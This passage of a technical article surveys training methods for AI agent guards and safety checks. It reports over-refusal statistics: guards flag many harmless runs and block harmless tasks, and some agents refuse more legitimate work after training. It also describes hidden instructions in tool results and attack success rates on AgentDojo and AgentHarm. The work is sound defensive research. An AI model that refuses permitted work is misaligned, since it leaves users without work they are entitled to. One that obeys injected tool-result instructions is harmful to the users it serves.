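They also trained a guard on only two sources of risk, malicious requests and instructions hidden in outside material, and tested it on six others, such as misleading information and corrupted tool results. It judged 74.9% of the trajectories correctly, compared with 49.6% for the untrained model and 76.8% for a guard trained on all eight sources. This is better evidence of generalization than the household agent's results. However, StepGen draws its risks from the same classification as the test benchmark,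 so the test trajectories may resemble the training data in other ways.

### Over-blocking and Balance-GRPO

Supervised training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases did not stop the guard from objecting too often. It caught 91.1% of unsafe cases but accepted only 69.3% of safe ones.

Zheng and colleagues then applied Balance-GRPO, a version of the GRPO method described earlier. The guard generates eight answers for each example. An answer scores 0.5 for the correct label and another 0.5 if it also names the correct source of risk. Balance-GRPO multiplies each answer's advantage by two weights. One is larger for whichever label is rarer in the batch, and the other is larger for whichever label the guard currently gets wrong more often. If accuracy is 75% on safe cases and 88% on unsafe ones, and the target gap is zero, the second weight for safe cases is about 1 + 2 × 0.13 = 1.26.

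The last column of the table is the average of the two accuracies.

| Training | Safe cases | Unsafe cases | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.3 | 91.1 | 21.8 | 80.2 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 75.3 | 88.3 | 13.0 | 81.8 |
| Same, safe cases always weighted more | 85.4 | 77.5 | 7.9 | 81.5 |
| Supervised, then Balance-GRPO | 78.4 | 86.4 | 8.0 | 82.4 |

Balance-GRPO reduced the gap from 13.0 points with ordinary GRPO to 8.0, but it raised the average by only 0.6. The guard mostly became less likely to flag runs as unsafe in general, and only slightly better at telling safe from unsafe. This resembles a change in an agent's general preference for a command, with little change in the part of the score that depends on the context. The results were more favorable on 100 hand-labeled agent runs, where accuracy rose from 68% to 76% on safe runs and from 82% to 88% on unsafe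 ones, although these gains amount to four runs and three runs.

Even a general shift can be useful. Zheng and colleagues had the guard monitor an agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in which some tool results contain hidden instructions. When the guard was trained with Balance-GRPO instead of GRPO, the agent completed 90.7% of harmless tasks instead of 85.3%, while the share of successful attacks rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. Without a guard, 25.1% of attacks succeeded. The guard interfered more with harmless tasks on AgentHarm, which contains malicious requests and harmless counterparts. It cut the average score for carrying out malicious requests from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of the harmless ones fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

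The remaining errors suggest that the guard still relies partly on which tool the agent uses. Of its 307 false alarms on the benchmarks, 134 were for harmless uses of sensitive tools, and another 79 were for runs in which the agent had met something suspicious and handled it safely. StepGen's harmless trajectories and safe continuations target these two kinds of error, so such examples evidently reduce the guard's reliance on shortcuts but don't eliminate it.

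### Choosing between two histories

StepGen presents each situation separately. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, instead put two situations in one prompt and train the model to tell them apart. In the coding version, the model sees a patch, which is a change to a program that fixes a bug, and two trajectories of agents working on that program. It has to name the trajectory that led to the patch by answering A or B. The loss for one example is

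$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\operatorname{clip}(\ell^{+}-\ell^{-},\,-c,\,c)\big)$$

Here ℓ⁺ is the model's logit for the correct letter and ℓ⁻ is its logit for the wrong one. The clip function limits the difference to the range from −*c* to *c*, so a pair stops affecting training once the model separates the letters clearly. Xu and colleagues add this loss to ordinary GRPO training on coding tasks, with a weight of 0.005.

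The two trajectories must be similar enough that the model can't take a shortcut. Starting from 66,000 trajectories, Xu and colleagues kept only pairs from the same version of the same program, with related but different bugs and patches that changed the same function in the same file. They then blanked out the edits, which would have revealed the answer. They used GPT-5.4 to reject pairs with other giveaways, such as a large difference in length or only one agent having opened the relevant file, and reviewed the unclear cases by hand. About 1,000 pairs remained.

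With this training, an 8-billion-parameter coding model fixed 30.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports. GRPO alone, with the same total number of training examples, reached 28.0%. The same pairs didn't help when used in other ways. When Xu and colleagues first gave the model supervised training on the correct letters, it fixed only 6.4% of the bugs. When they treated the letter choice as another GRPO task with its own reward, it fixed 27.6%.

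The model with supervised training still learned the selection task. Both it and the model trained with the new loss picked the right context 85% to 93% of the time. A model can therefore become good at judging contexts without acting any better. Training on one-letter answers probably damaged the supervised model's ability to work through many steps, as Xu and colleagues suggest. This would have happened whether or not the pairs contained exploitable giveaways, so the supervised model's failure doesn't show that there were none. Xu and colleagues take it as a sign that there were none, because otherwise the model with the best selection accuracy should have improved most.

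None of this work concerned safety, but the task could be adapted. Developers could show the agent the command `rm -r data` and two histories, one from the records folder and one from the scratch folder, and ask which history makes the command appropriate. A general aversion to deletion can't help the agent choose, because the command is the same in both. But the agent would answer with the letter of a history, so training wouldn't directly change how likely it is to issue the command. Since agents often act against their own judgment, this task could only supplement branch pairs.

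The screening would apply more directly. Branch pairs and reversed pairs could come from nearly identical histories, and a reviewer could reject any two pairs in which the length, folder names or file types reveal which command is right.

### A written check before the tool call

Another way to make the agent use the context is to have it describe the risk before it acts. In MOSAIC, the method in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, the agent writes a plan, optionally adds a safety check, and then calls a tool, answers the user or refuses. The check can cover possible harm, permissions and whether the action is reversible. Training rewards safer trajectories and correct formatting, and it penalizes turns of more than 400 tokens, so the agent has to learn when a check is worth the extra tokens.

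The researchers tested three models on AgentHarm, which pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that differs only in intent. The difference in the table is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points. Arrows show the change from before training to after.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference | Turns with a check after training |
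|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 61 → 72 | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 73 → 66 | 0.1% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 51 → 69 | 30.5% |

Qwen2.5 learned to separate harmful requests from harmless ones better. Qwen3 became more cautious in general, and its refusals rose more on harmless requests than on harmful ones. Phi-4 had refused too much before training and became much more useful, but also less safe. For example, the success rate of attacks that insert an instruction into the user's prompt rose from 19% to 28%.

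The check seems to have helped Qwen2.5 refuse harmful requests. A version without it, which could still plan and refuse, turned down only 59% of them. The version with the check apparently acted on what it wrote there.

That doesn't show that the check reflects recognition. An agent that learned to write the same warning before every tool call could become more likely to refuse whatever the situation. After training, Qwen2.5's checks averaged 36 tokens per turn on harmless tasks and 37 on harmful ones, up from 9 and 17, so they had become longer but less selective. Phi-4's checks averaged 11 tokens on harmless tasks and 81 on harmful ones, which fits recognition better, yet Phi-4 was the model that became less safe. Qwen3 wrote almost no checks, so they can't explain how its behavior changed. The reward may also encourage empty caution, because the language model that compares two trajectories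 can choose the one that sounds more careful.

Evaluators could learn more from two small changes to the fan scene. First, they could switch off the fan and see whether the agent's check still mentions electricity. If it does, the warning is a learned phrase. Second, they could leave the fan running and replace the agent's check with one stating that the fan is off and unplugged. If the agent switches off the fan anyway, it may be relying on the image, or it may have learned to switch off fans regardless of the check. If it wipes the fan at once, the check determines the action. An agent that recognizes the risk should at least write a different check when the facts change, and act accordingly.

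Branch pairs could train such a check directly, though, as noted earlier, reasoning before the command receives much of the gradient. Reversed pairs would then need checks too, because otherwise the agent would see only checks that find a danger.

### Training only selected tokens

When a risk is spread over several earlier turns, all the evidence is in the history, and only a few tokens of the next output show whether the agent has connected that evidence. Dai and colleagues chose their training tokens with this in mind when they added a component to steer a frozen model away from harmful requests split into innocent parts.

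For each conversation, the model's own next output was compared with a safe response that ends the task. If the model already stopped properly, it was not trained on that conversation. If it decided to stop but failed to issue the command that ends the task, it was trained only on the tokens for that command. In all other cases it was trained on the whole safe response, with four times the normal weight on the first 16 tokens of reasoning and on the tokens that select the command.

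The weights had a large effect in a small test with 30 harmful tasks. No attack succeeded with both weights, but ten succeeded without the extra weight on the opening tokens, and six without the extra weight on the command. Doubling the command's weight to eight let three attacks through, so more weight isn't always better. The settings were chosen using these same tests, which probably overstates the best result.

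The idea should also suit branch pairs, where a long continuation can outweigh the choice of command. But selecting tokens only focuses training on the decision and doesn't ensure that the decision depends on the right evidence. On AgentDojo, where the harmful instruction comes from a tool result, the component reduced successful attacks only from 20.7% to 13.1% on one model, compared with a drop from 62.2% to 5.5% on requests split over several turns. It apparently learned something fairly specific to the split requests.

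The safe response in this training data is always to stop, so the agent never sees an example of a safer alternative, such as archiving a folder instead of deleting it. To protect normal behavior, Dai and colleagues keep the model's predictions on harmless conversations close to those of the original model. They found no unnecessary refusals in 50 harmless tasks, which is encouraging but compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

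### A recipe for the deletion example

The recipe below combines these ideas for the agent that has to clear the `data` folder. It follows from the argument so far, but it is untested as a whole.

| Purpose | What `data` holds | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch pair | The only copy of a clinic's records | `mv data /archive` | `rm -r data` |
| Reversed pair | Files a program can recreate | `rm -r data` | `mv data /archive` |
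| Same harm, different command | The only copy of a clinic's records | `mv data /archive` | `find data -delete` |
| Reversal of that command | Files a program can recreate | `find data -delete` | `mv data /archive` |

The command `find data -delete` also removes the folder and everything in it. It needs its own reversed pair, because otherwise the agent could learn that the command is always forbidden. The first two pairs make the preference for each action depend on the folder, and the other two give the agent a reason to connect different commands that have the same effect.

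The histories should differ only in the fact that decides whether deletion is harmful, and this fact should vary across the dataset. Some pairs could include a note that a program recreates the files, and others a log of a recent, verified backup. Both outputs should begin with the same neutral description of the folder and end with the command. A supervised loss term can keep the chosen action likely. After a first round of training, developers should sample what the agent proposes for the records folder and reject any new action that would destroy the files.

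The balance between branch pairs and reversed pairs matters from the first update. Let *G* again be the general preference for archiving over deleting, and suppose there are *N*_b branch pairs and *N*_r reversed pairs. Every margin starts at zero, so each branch pair pushes *G* up by the same amount as each reversed pair pushes it down. The total push is proportional to

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,(N_b-N_r)$$

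With equal numbers it is zero, and the loss can fall only if the agent responds to the context.

In the earlier example, the log-odds of deletion were 6 for the temporary files and 1 for the records. Suppose balanced training raises the first by 4 and lowers the second by 4, to 10 and −3. The agent then deletes the records 5% of the time, the same as after a general shift of −4, but it almost always deletes the temporary files. The measure *D*, which compares the changes in the two folders, is 8 instead of 0.

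The more precise agent does worse when it misreads the context. If it mistakes the records for temporary files, it will delete them almost every time, whereas the agent with the general aversion would spare them in 12% of cases. Developers may therefore want somewhat fewer reversed pairs for irreversible actions, and accept some unnecessary archiving.

Evaluators should keep one command and one hazard out of the training data and use them for testing. The command could be `truncate -s 0 data/*`, which empties the files in the folder without deleting them. The hazard could be exposing data rather than losing it. Suppose a colleague on a shared server can't open the folder. The agent can either give that person access or run `chmod -R 777 data`, which opens the files to every user. Running that command would be harmful if the folder holds patient records, but not if it holds a public dataset.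 Before training, evaluators should check that the model can name this danger when asked.

They should then compare the agent with one trained on the same number of ordinary branch pairs, measuring both before and after training. If the recipe works, its agent should have a larger *D* for the commands it trained on, and also for `truncate` and the exposure hazard. If *D* were larger only for the trained commands, the agent would have learned when to use those two commands without recognizing the harm they share. If the agent trained on ordinary pairs did equally well on all these tests, the base model's existing knowledge was probably enough, and the reversed pairs were unnecessary.
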